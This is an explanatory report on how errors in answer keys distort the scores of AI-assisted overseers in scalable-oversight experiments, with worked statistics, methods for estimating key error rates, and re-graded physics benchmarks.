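# Scoring AI-assisted overseers when the answer key contains errors

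## How overseers are scored and what a wrong key does

An oversight experiment tests whether people, or AI models weaker than the one they supervise, can with help judge work that they could not judge reliably alone. The overseer, who gives the verdict, may be a person, a model, or a person working with a model. The overseer gets help through an oversight protocol, such as a chat with an AI system, a written critique of the answer under review, or a debate between two AI systems arguing for opposite answers. Researchers compare the overseer's verdicts with an answer key, usually compiled from experts' answers, and report the share that match. These experiments are part of a wider research programme called scalable oversight. Researchers pursue it because developers use human judgements to train and test their models, and those judgements become less dependable as the models' work becomes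 harder to check.

Answer keys contain mistakes. When the key is wrong, an overseer loses a mark for answering correctly and gains one for making the same mistake as the key. The published score mixes both effects with what the experiment set out to measure.

### The sandwiching design

If nobody can check the AI's answers, nobody can check the overseer's verdicts on them either. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem, called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which the AI's ability falls between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the AI without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts grade the result. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with an AI more able than any expert, except that the experts can still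 check whether they succeeded.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of the idea at the AI company Anthropic. One of its two tasks used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions taken largely from practice exams for students and professionals. Participants answered 100 questions while chatting with a language model and a different 100 without help. They averaged 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the model. These averages exclude one of the five participants, who scored 84% unaided and so knew too much to count as a non-expert. The model alone scored between 57.2% and 65.6%, depending on the prompt. For expert performance, the paper cites a published estimate that a committee of experts would reach 90%.

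Unlike Cotra's design, the experiment had no expert grading the answers. Bowman and colleagues instead marked them against the labels that came with the dataset. This made the experiment much easier to run, but it removed the person who might have noticed that a label was mistaken. There was reason to doubt some labels, since the team's pilots had found recurring formatting errors in MMLU, though the maintainers fixed the most systematic of these before the main run. The interface also showed the keyed answer after each question, so a participant who correctly answered a wrongly keyed item would have been told immediately that she was wrong.

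### A current experiment, and where keys come from

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built on that work with two-answer questions. In the first of their two studies, 192 people recruited online each judged four questions, one each from contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The team chose the questions so that OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the AI in the study, got exactly three in four right when it answered directly. Participants first gave a probability for each answer unaided, then questioned the model in open chat, then revised their probabilities. Before the chat, half of them also read one argument from the model for each answer. A response counted as correct if it put more than 50% on the keyed answer.

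Before any help, participants scored 55%, slightly better than a coin toss. They scored 69% after chat alone and 73% after chat plus the paired arguments. The model scored 75% by itself, so the human-AI teams did not beat it, unlike the teams in the 2022 experiment. The paired arguments did not improve overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the earlier participants did well on MMLU partly by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

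The two groups in that study differ by four points. A key with errors on several percent of its items can shift scores by a similar amount, so the key's source matters. For law and medicine, the team took questions from an exam-preparation book and a surgery textbook and kept the keyed answer plus one wrong option. For Lojban, a parser (a program that checks grammar) confirmed that one sentence was valid and the other was not. The parser might have bugs and the books might have misprints, and there is no reason to expect the same error rate from both.

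Other teams get their keys by vote. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. The key was the majority verdict of three raters specially trained in fact-checking. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of these labels by hand and call them "very accurate", but give no figure. Unaided workers scored 75.1% and the AI fact-checker 87.7%. The AI therefore disagreed with the majority verdict on roughly one sentence in eight, and the score counts each disagreement as an AI error. Jain and colleagues also expect expert keys to become harder to collect as AI systems improve, which would make the scoring least reliable on the questions where oversight matters most.

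Researchers can do without human labels when a program can check the work. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models oversee stronger ones by judging whether code or a puzzle solution was correct. The answer key came from running the code on test cases or checking whether the puzzle solution exactly matched the hidden target. The researchers chose these tasks after a survey showed that most available benchmarks were either too easy for current models or noisily labelled.

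### Three faults behind one lost mark

Suppose the true answer to a question is one half. An overseer who answers "one third" is wrong and should lose the mark. An overseer who answers "one half" also loses the mark if the key mistakenly gives "one third", which is a key error. If an overseer types "1/2" and the key gives "0.5", a program that compares the two character by character scores the answer as wrong, even though both the overseer and the key are right. This fault in the comparison is usually called a marking error.

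All three produce the same zero in the results file, but finding them takes different skills. Anyone careful can catch a marking error by comparing the verdict with the key. Catching a key error takes someone who can solve the problem, and oversight experiments deliberately use problems that most people cannot solve.

Fixed answer options remove most problems with wording, but scores can still depend on marking rules that substitute for a judgement. The fact-checking workers could choose "Can't confidently assess", and Jain and colleagues scored that choice as incorrect, so workers who admitted doubt count as mistaken in their 75.1% figure. Recchia and colleagues did not count a response of exactly 50% as correct in their first study, but gave it half a mark in their second. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which people with and without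 an AI assistant had ten minutes per case to check whether court cases met a list of legal requirements. When time ran out, the software entered "satisfied" for every requirement the reviewer had not finished. A reviewer could therefore gain or lose credit for a judgement she never made. If one group ran out of time more often than the other, the rule would also affect the comparison between them.

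Marking errors can also raise an overseer's score. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant answered correctly although the model's direct answer was wrong. In four of them, the participant appeared to have entered the opposite of what they meant and earned a mark as a result. The reading covered only responses already scored as correct, so it could not find slips that lost a participant a mark.

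Whether a fault counts as a marking error or a key error depends on whose score it affects. If a set of test cases rejects a sound program, the program's author suffers a marking error. But the overseers in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues were judging whether the program was sound, and the test result was their key. An overseer who correctly called the program sound would lose a mark because of a key error. The team used CodeContests+, a version of an older programming benchmark with new test cases that accept more of the correct programs and fewer of the faulty ones, which also made the overseers' key more accurate.

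### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers faced this problem long before oversight experiments existed. To evaluate a new test for an infection (the index test), they give it to a group of patients and compare the results with those of an established method, such as a laboratory culture (the reference standard). Cultures miss some infections, and when the new test detects one of these, the comparison counts the correct result as a false positive, which makes the new test look less accurate than it is. Scoring an overseer on questions with two possible answers has the same structure, with the overseer's verdicts as the index test and the answer key as the reference standard. Most of the known remedies for a flawed key were developed for medical tests and rely on medical assumptions.

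### The four cells

We assume from here on that the marking works perfectly. The overseer and the key can then each be right or wrong on an item, which gives four combinations. The table is for items with two possible answers.

| | Key right | Key wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overseer right** | Verdict matches key: earns a mark | Verdict differs from key: loses a mark | *a* |
| **Overseer wrong** | Verdict differs from key: loses a mark | Verdict matches key: earns a mark (*r*) | 1 − *a* |
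| **All items** | 1 − *e* | *e* | 1 |

True accuracy, *a*, is the share of items on which the overseer is right, which is the total of the top row. The key error rate, *e*, is the share on which the key is wrong, the total of the second column. The shared-error rate, *r*, is the share on which both are wrong, the lower right-hand cell. The measured score, *m*, is the share on which the overseer agrees with the key. When each item has two possible answers, *m* is the sum of the upper left-hand cell and *r*, because if the overseer and the key are both wrong, their answers must match. With four options, as in MMLU, their wrong answers may differ, and those items count toward *r* but not *m*.

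An experimenter who has only the verdicts and the key can compute *m* but none of the other three. The results file shows which items matched, but not whether the verdict and the key were both right or both wrong.

Even true accuracy, *a*, measures only whether the overseer's verdict is correct, whatever the reasoning behind it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that an overseer can correctly reject a faulty solution without finding the actual fault, and that such a success may not carry over to other problems. They assembled datasets in which experts validated the solutions or identified the specific errors. Such labels are slow and expensive to produce, which helps explain why most experiments only count verdicts.

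### A worked example

Suppose a test has 1,000 items with two possible answers each, and the key is wrong on 100 of them, so *e* is 10%. The overseer is actually right on 60% of the items unaided, 75% with protocol A, and 85% with protocol B. Suppose also that the overseer's errors are independent of the key's, so the overseer is equally likely to be wrong whether the key is right or wrong.

Under protocol A, the overseer is right on 75% of the 900 correctly keyed items and earns 675 marks. The other 225 are real mistakes. The overseer is also right on 75% of the 100 wrongly keyed items, but these 75 correct verdicts contradict the key and earn nothing. The remaining 25 are wrong in the same way as the key and do earn marks, so *r* is 2.5%. The total is 675 + 25 = 700 marks out of 1,000, a measured score of 70%.

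The key is wrong on a tenth of the items, but the score falls by only five points because the 25 undeserved marks offset part of the 75 that the overseer should have received. The same steps give the other two scores.

| Condition | True accuracy (*a*) | Measured score (*m*) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided overseer | 60% | 58% |
| Protocol A | 75% | 70% |
| Protocol B | 85% | 78% |

The score understates accuracy more for better overseers. The shortfall is two points for the unaided overseer, five under protocol A and seven under protocol B. An overseer with true accuracy *a* gets a measured score of *m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*, where *e* is the key's error rate. With *e* at 10%, an overseer who never made a mistake would score 90%. The shortfall also affects anything computed from these scores, including the "performance gap recovered", which divides an overseer's gain over a weak baseline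 by the distance from that baseline to a strong ceiling.

The example's assumption that the overseer's errors are independent of the key's is the easiest to doubt. An AI assistant may well have learned from the same textbook that supplied the key, including its misprints, and an overseer who trusts the assistant will repeat them. If the overseer shared the key's error on 35 of the 100 wrongly keyed items instead of 25, the measured score would rise from 70% to 72%, even though the overseer was still right on 750 items overall.

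## Finding out how often and where the key is wrong

Correcting a score for key errors requires an estimate of the key error rate, *e*. How much a given *e* distorts the score depends on whether the rate differs between classes of answer, whether errors are more common on hard items and, for items with more than two options, how often a wrong overseer gives the same answer as a wrong key.

A key's error rate can differ greatly between the answers it accepts and those it rejects, and a single overall rate would hide the difference. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, studied a benchmark on which AI models translate plain-language questions into database queries. An automatic key runs each model's query and a reference query on several databases and accepts the model's query if the results agree. Two experts who could not see the key's decisions judged queries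 from two models. They judged 17.7% and 15.1% of the accepted queries to be wrong, but only 36.8% and 36.3% of the rejected ones. If the experts were right, the key was wrong about one time in six when it accepted a query and more than three times in five when it rejected one.

Benchmark builders can also unintentionally concentrate key errors in hard items. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, sent a question to human reviewers only if leading AI models had failed it. A wrongly keyed question passes this filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter lets through 190 correctly keyed questions and nearly all of the 50 wrongly keyed ones, so the key error rate rises from 5% to about 21% before any human review.

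### Re-marking a random sample

The basic procedure is to draw items at random from the whole test and have qualified people answer them again without seeing the key or the overseer's verdicts. These people should be free to report that a question has no single correct answer. The experimenter then compares their answers with the key.

A sample used to estimate how often the key is wrong should be drawn from the whole test. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain apparent model failures, so for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* they had physicists review only 98 of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, those on which the grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The physicists found a faulty question or key in 86, which is 88% of the questions reviewed and 43% of the full set. Neither figure estimates the overall rate. The 43% is a minimum,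 because nobody checked the questions on which the model had matched the key, where the two might share a mistake.

Hiding the key takes more work, since solving a problem is usually slower than checking an answer, but some evidence suggests it is worthwhile. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked AI models to look for errors in physics solutions. When the prompt presented a solution's wrong answer as known to be correct, the models flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these faulty solutions than when it gave the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when it gave no answer. Human experts may be harder to sway, but a re-marker who sees the keyed answer first could take the same shortcut of trusting it.

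### How wide the interval stays

Suppose experts re-mark 200 items and find 20 key errors. The estimate of *e* is 10%. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the share found wrong, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 6.6% to 14.9%. An overseer who is truly right on 75% of two-option items, with errors independent of the key's, would score 71.7% at the low end and 67.5% at the high end. That spread is about as large as the difference between the two groups in the first study by Recchia and colleagues.

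Halving the width of the interval around the estimated error rate requires checking roughly four times as many items. For example, 80 errors in 800 items give an interval of 8.1% to 12.3%. If the score concerns only the 1,000 items in a particular test, a sample of 200 covers a fifth of them, which narrows the interval by about a tenth.

Estimating the key's error rate separately for each class makes the estimates less precise. If the 200 items include 100 keyed "yes" with 5 errors and 100 keyed "no" with 15, the intervals are 2.2% to 11.2% and 9.3% to 23.3%. On four-option items, the rate at which a wrong overseer matches a wrong key must be estimated from even fewer cases. An overseer who is wrong on a quarter of the 20 wrongly keyed items supplies only five.

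*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of publications with human annotation reported an error rate. Those that did used a median sample of 200, and nearly all the resulting intervals were very wide. For *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which introduced a benchmark on UK public-health guidance, researchers reviewed a larger sample of 800 randomly chosen questions and estimated that 5.5% of the benchmark was invalid or ambiguous, with an interval of 4.1% to 7.3%.

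Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, show how to choose a sample size based on the widest confidence interval one can tolerate. They also propose acceptance sampling, in which reviewers check a batch of labels and pass or fail the whole set depending on whether the number of errors exceeds a chosen limit. This can cut the sample by up to half, but it doesn't provide a value of *e* to use in a correction.

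### When the re-markers are wrong

The interval accounts only for sampling error, but re-markers also make mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of 200 two-option items, and the re-markers are wrong on 5% of items, independently of the key. They catch 19 of the 20 key errors but also dispute 9 of the 180 correct answers. The experimenter counts 28 apparent key errors and estimates *e* at 14% instead of 10%. Re-markers who learned from the same textbook as the key's author would lower the estimate by repeating the key's mistakes.

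An older example shows how much can depend on who settles disagreements with the key. For *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, a participant answered 250 randomly chosen questions. The researchers judged the disagreements with their own key themselves. They suspected a real dispute on 2% of the questions and attributed the participant's other disagreements to mistakes, which may have been right.

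It is safer to have two people re-mark each item separately. If either disagrees with the key, a third expert chooses between the answers without knowing which came from the key. Yeadon and colleagues used a similar method for their physics solutions. The lead author settled conflicts between human and AI annotations without knowing the source of each label. This still cannot catch a mistake that everyone shares.

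For the same reason, agreement between experts is not an error rate. Two experts who are each wrong on 5% of two-option items agree on 90.5% of them if their errors are independent, and on all of them if they make the same errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* gives an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4%, from a second audit of 200 questions, which readers could easily mistake for *e*. Such rates also depend on how disagreement is counted. On a health-focused subset, the rate was 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count as disagreement.

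How often annotators agree also depends on the task. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether a solution's final answer was correct, but only 43% of the time on which step first went wrong.

### Some published rates

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, has one of the highest published error rates. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. The revision released that June addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to the *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

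| Source | Items examined | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Healthy LLMs?* | 800 questions drawn at random | Invalid or ambiguous question | 5.5% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, selected as text-only, exact-answer and needing several steps of reasoning | Incorrect or unphysical reference answer | 16% (16 of 99) |
| Liu and colleagues | Questions flagged by AI plus a sample of others, weighted to represent all 508 | Reference query that experts judged defective | 17.5% |
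| Epoch AI | The whole FrontierMath benchmark | Problem with an error that led to correction or removal | 42% |
| Ansari and colleagues | All 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, on condensed-matter physics | Faulty question or reference solution, including missing assumptions | 60% (30 of 50) |

Part of this spread comes from differences in what counts as an error. Yeadon and colleagues dropped 11 of their 99 questions during labelling because they were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer. For example, the reference answer to a question on metal fatigue assumed a maximum of ten million load cycles, but one million is an equally standard choice. Counting these 11 questions as errors would raise the error rate from 16% to about a quarter.

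Ambiguous questions usually lower an overseer's score less than wrong keys do. Most of the invalid questions in *Healthy LLMs?* had two equally good options, one of which was the keyed answer. On those questions, someone who knew the subject would still match the key about half the time, so the team put the highest achievable score at about 97% rather than 94.5%.

An error rate of 5% to 20% seems a reasonable working assumption for a key that nobody has re-marked, though the rate may be well above 20% for research-level questions. Researchers may be more inclined to audit benchmarks they already distrust, which would make published error rates higher than the typical rate.

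### Errors cluster by item and by labeller

The simplest corrections treat key errors as randomly distributed across items. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, tested this on 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators had labelled each pair according to whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They used a statistical framework to split labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the lasting habits of the annotator and passing conditions such as fatigue, and found that all three contributed.

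The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. For a typical annotator, that means an error rate of roughly 35% instead of 6%. Surface features such as sentence length and word overlap had almost no predictive value once the model included ambiguity. The ninefold figure needs some caution, because the researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the same annotations they were trying to explain. The data also cover only one task and four people.

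The team then tried a different definition, counting a label as an error only if the annotator later rejected it. Under that definition, most of the variation was between annotators and very little was between items. An experimenter should therefore record who wrote the key for each item and check that the re-marked sample includes items from every contributor.

Clustered errors also make majority-vote keys less accurate, including the three-rater key that Jain and colleagues used. Suppose three raters answer two-option questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. If every item is equally difficult and the raters' errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of items. Now suppose each rater is wrong 34% of the time on the hardest fifth of items and 4% of the time on the rest. Each rater is still wrong 10% of the time overall, but the majority is wrong on 5.7% of items.

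### Finding suspect items with item response theory

Item response theory, a statistical method developed for analysing exams, can help find items where the key is likely to be wrong. It estimates each test-taker's ability and how the chance of matching the key on each item changes with ability. Stronger test-takers normally match a correct key more often than weaker ones do, but they tend to match a wrong key less often, because more of them give the true answer.

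Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied this idea to the answers of 114 AI models on seven benchmarks. In their model, the probability that a test-taker of ability θ matches the key is

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) σ(*k*(θ − *b*))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, *b* is the item's difficulty and *k* is how sharply the item separates strong from weak models. The floor *c* allows for guessing, and the ceiling *d* is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0. They flagged the item if the second version, in which agreement falls as ability rises, explained the answers better.

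The method flagged 874 of 19,164 items. The share flagged ranged from under 1% in some mathematics sets to 32% in one set of chat responses. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, judged 95% of the top 200 to be mislabelled, excluding subjective items. It had read other strong models' arguments first, so the check was not independent of the disagreements that produced the flags.

The method also flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark in which two expert validators answered every question correctly. Land and Bikel treat these as false alarms. Weaker models had apparently guessed, while stronger ones settled on the same tempting wrong answer. Oversight experiments often use hard questions where this kind of mistake is likely, so a flag alone justifies re-marking an item but not changing its key.

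The flags also cannot replace a random sample. About 81% of the flagged items, or roughly 710, were mislabelled or subjective. Only 3% of the unflagged items were, but there were over 18,000 of them, so the flags missed about 550 such items.

Agreement with wrong keys can also vary widely between models. In the study, one reward model (a model trained to score other models' responses) matched the key on 78% of flagged preference items, while its peers averaged 38%. Land and Bikel suspect that it was trained on overlapping data or tuned too closely to the benchmark, but they could not inspect its training data. Experimenters should therefore measure the matching rate for the overseer they are scoring rather than borrow another's.

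Flags are most useful for deciding where to spend experts' time. Suppose a method flags 100 of 1,000 items. Experts re-mark all 100 and find 60 key errors, then re-mark a random 150 of the other 900 and find 6. That 4% rate implies 36 errors among the 900, so the estimated total is 96 and *e* is 9.6%. Pooling the 250 re-marked items would have given 26%. Liu and colleagues used this kind of weighting to get the 17.5% in the table. Their experts judged 54.8% of the AI-flagged questions defective, about three times the estimated rate for the whole benchmark.

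## Reading one overseer's score

The earlier formula for the measured score assumed two possible answers, so every item on which overseer and key were both wrong earned a mark. With more possible answers, only some of those items do. Let *c* be the chance that a wrong overseer gives the same answer as a wrong key. If the errors are still independent, the measured score is

*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*ec*

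With two possible answers, *c* is 1. With *K* options, if a wrong overseer is equally likely to choose any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones, *c* is 1/(*K* − 1), or one third for four options. On open questions, such as those asking for a number or a name, two mistakes rarely match, so *c* is close to 0. A tempting wrong option raises *c*. If one wrong option on four-option items accounts for 70% of the overseer's mistakes and 70% of the key's, and the other two wrong options split the rest evenly, *c* is 0.54.

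An overseer who is always right loses marks only on the wrongly keyed items, so she scores 1 − *e* in every format. Below that ceiling, each extra point of true accuracy adds 1 − *e*(1 + *c*) points to the score. The table calls this amount the slope.

| Key error rate (*e*) | Ceiling, all formats | Slope, two answers | Slope, four options | Slope, open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
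| 5% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

When there are more possible answers, the slope is steeper but an overseer with the same accuracy scores lower, because fewer of her mistakes happen to match a wrong answer in the key. With *e* at 10%, an overseer who is right on 75% of items scores 70% with two answers, 68.3% with four options and 67.5% with open answers.

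Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that 1 − *e* is the highest score any classifier can reach on average, and that a classifier whose score approaches it is also approaching perfect accuracy. The proof assumes that, for each true answer, the key gives that answer more often than any particular wrong one, and that the key's mistakes depend only on the true answer. The second assumption is doubtful for most keys, since labelling errors are more common on ambiguous items. If that assumption fails, a perfect overseer still scores 1 − *e*, but an overseer who makes the key's mistakes can score higher.

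### Scores that level off

Suppose a better protocol raises an overseer's true accuracy on four-option items from 95% to 98%, with *e* at 10%. Her score rises from 85.7% to 88.3%, so her apparent error rate falls by less than a fifth, although her true error rate falls by more than half. Someone who expects good overseers to approach 100% would conclude that her accuracy is stuck in the high eighties and that she still has plenty to learn. This is an example of false saturation, in which scores level off near 1 − *e* while true accuracy is still rising or has almost no room left to rise.

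When an overseer is nearly always right, most of the lost marks come from errors in the key. On two-answer items with *e* at 10%, key errors account for a quarter of the marks lost by an overseer who is right 75% of the time, two thirds at 95% and more than nine tenths at 99%. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) gives the example of a spam filter that misclassifies 0.5% of messages. If 6% of the labels are wrong, the filter will appear to misclassify between 5.5% and 6.5%, depending on how many of its errors fall on mislabelled messages.

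Something similar happened on a vision benchmark built from images that models had gotten wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled? (2026)* reports that the score of the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when corrected labels counted as right alongside the original ones. About half of the errors originally counted against that model were on images for which the key had no correct answer.

Small differences near the ceiling also take many items to measure. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, asked how many imperfectly labelled items are worth one perfectly labelled item when the error rate is known and the errors are independent. They found that the number can be surprisingly low. The number is higher for very accurate overseers. With two answers and *e* at 10%, comparing the sampling variances gives about 1.8 items for an overseer who is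 right 75% of the time, 4 at 95% and 15 at 99%.

"Saturation" can also mean that a benchmark no longer separates the best systems. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows. If the scores cluster without nearing that maximum, they call it stagnation. Their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. By this index, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

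The index cannot detect false saturation, because it takes the best observed score as the ceiling instead of estimating 1 − *e*. It can have the same value for five nearly perfect models scored with a bad key and five mediocre models scored with a perfect key. The number of benchmarks counted as saturated also depends on how the standard error is calculated. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if a test of *n* items had only √*n*. On a 1,000-item test with a best score of 90% and a fifth-best of 88%, the index is 0.94, or "very high". With the full 1,000 items in the calculation, it is 0.13, or "low". If those were two-answer items with *e* at 10%, the better system would be making no mistakes and the other would be wrong on one item in forty. In the study's sensitivity check, using the full item count largely preserved the ranking of benchmarks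 but left only 18% of them in the same category.

GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark mentioned earlier, is a current case where the cause of the plateau matters. The evaluation company Vals AI has stopped running it on new models because it considers the benchmark saturated. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, the three best scores as of 1 September 2026 were 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The top score could come from a perfect model and a key with about 4.5% errors, or from a perfect key and a model that is wrong on about 4.5% of questions. The six questions on which Land and Bikel found strong models agreeing on a wrong answer suggest that model errors cause at least part of the gap. Determining how much would require re-marking the questions the top models still miss.

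### Scores above the ceiling

If a fraction *e* of the key's answers are wrong, an overseer can score clearly above 1 − *e* only by repeating some of those errors. Correctly keyed items can contribute at most 1 − *e* to a score of *m*, so the rest must come from wrongly keyed items. The overseer must therefore have repeated at least (*m* − (1 − *e*))/*e* of the key's errors.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP (2026)* describes such a case in RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents that models sort into categories. About 10.5% of its labels are wrong, so a model that always chose the correct category would score about 89.5%, yet the audit discusses a published result of 98.8%. If the error rate on the test documents is the same, that model must have reproduced at least about 89% of the wrong labels. It probably learned them from training documents that contain the same systematic mistakes.

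*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026 (2026)* reports that GPT-5.5 almost never repeated the answer key's mistakes on a different task, deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a given sentence. After experts changed the key on 211 items, GPT-5.5 gained a mark on 190 of them and lost one on 5. If the new labels are right, it had repeated the old key's mistake on about 2% of these items. The rate across the whole old key may be higher, because AI models proposed the corrections and were less likely to flag mistakes they shared with the key.

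A score below the ceiling of 1 − *e* doesn't rule out that the overseer is repeating the key's errors. An overseer who is right on 80% of items and repeats half of the key's errors may still score far below the ceiling.

### When the error rate is only an estimate

Both readings depend on knowing where the ceiling is. The earlier sample of 200 re-marked items put *e* between 6.6% and 14.9%, so the ceiling would be between 85.1% and 93.4%. Suppose an overseer scores 88% on two-answer items. If *e* is 6.6%, she is right on about 94% of them and has real mistakes to fix. If *e* is 10%, she is right on 97.5%. If *e* is 14.9%, her score is above the ceiling, and she must have repeated about a fifth of the key's errors. On a test of 1,000 items, the random choice of items could also shift her score by about two points either way.

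So only a score above the highest plausible ceiling, about 93% here, shows that the overseer repeats errors in the answer key. A claim that the overseer is nearly perfect needs a narrow interval for *e* and some evidence that the errors are independent.

A wide interval does less harm when the score is far from the ceiling. Santhoshkumar (2026), in *TamilEOT*, built a dataset for deciding whether a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished or is only pausing. An AI model supplied the labels, and a human listener checked 197 clips. Where the AI's label agreed with one from an earlier rule-based method, which was 62.3% of the test set, the labels were 99.3% accurate. On the other 37.7% they were 93.5% accurate. The ceiling is the weighted average:

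0.623 × 99.3% + 0.377 × 93.5% = 97.1%

The best detector scored 86.13%. If its errors are independent of the key's, it is truly right on about 88% of the clips, so label errors lower its score by only around two points. Santhoshkumar cautions that the ceiling is based on one listener and a small sample. The listener was also wrong on three clips, which were found because all seven AI labellers under comparison disagreed with the listener. If the 197 clips were a simple random sample, the interval for the ceiling would run from about 94% to 99%, well above the detector's score.

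The rule-based labels matched the listener on only 70.1% of the clips, because they recorded whether the speaker went on talking, while the listener judged whether the sentence was complete. A detector that judged completeness perfectly would have scored about 70% against those labels on the sampled clips, and the low score would have looked like the detector's failure.

### The physics benchmarks, re-graded

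The largest recent example of scores held down in this way is the physics study by Ansari and colleagues, who tested frontier models on six benchmarks of text-only questions with definite final answers. On four of them, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 502 questions and the original graders rejected its answers to 250. Physics PhD students reviewed all 250 rejections and attributed 143 (57%) to the question or its reference answer, 95 (38%) to the grader and 12 (5%) to the model. In this report's terms, the first group contains key errors and badly posed questions, and the second contains marking errors.

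For the other two benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, physicists reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them and fixed the faulty ones where they could. The table gives the causes and each model's average accuracy before and after correction.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | Question or key / grader / model at fault | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
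| PHYBench | 87 of 100 | 13 / 40 / 3 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100 | 26 / 48 / 0 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 7.5% → 84.8% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
| UGPhysics | 82 of 100 | 18 / 3 / 1 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 78.3% → 87.8% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 116 of 202 | 86 / 4 / 8 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 49 of 50 | 30 / unknown / 2 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
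| CritPt | 54 of 70 | 21 / unknown / 5 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

We can learn little about answer keys from the largest score increases. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most of the rejected answers were correct but in a form the grading program did not recognise. On CritPt, Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges the team reviewed when the team used its own reference answers and grading, before any repair to the questions. The official answers are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the original shortfall came from the key and how much from the grader.

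The physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam are a better test of the ceiling. If 86 of the 202 keys are unusable, a perfect model would score about 57%, which makes Sol's 47.3% look far less weak. The correction raises Sol's score mainly by shrinking the denominator. Sol's original score amounts to about 95 correct answers, which is already 82% of the remaining 116 questions. Shrinking the denominator is reasonable if the 86 questions are defective, but any key errors that Sol shared still count in its favour.

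The reviewers also saw the reference answer, the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, any of which could have swayed them. Where two people reviewed the same question, they disagreed in 56 of 196 cases. Most of these disagreements were about whether the question or the grader was at fault, and only 22 were about whether the model was. The finding that most rejections were not the model's fault is therefore more reliable than the split between question and grader errors.

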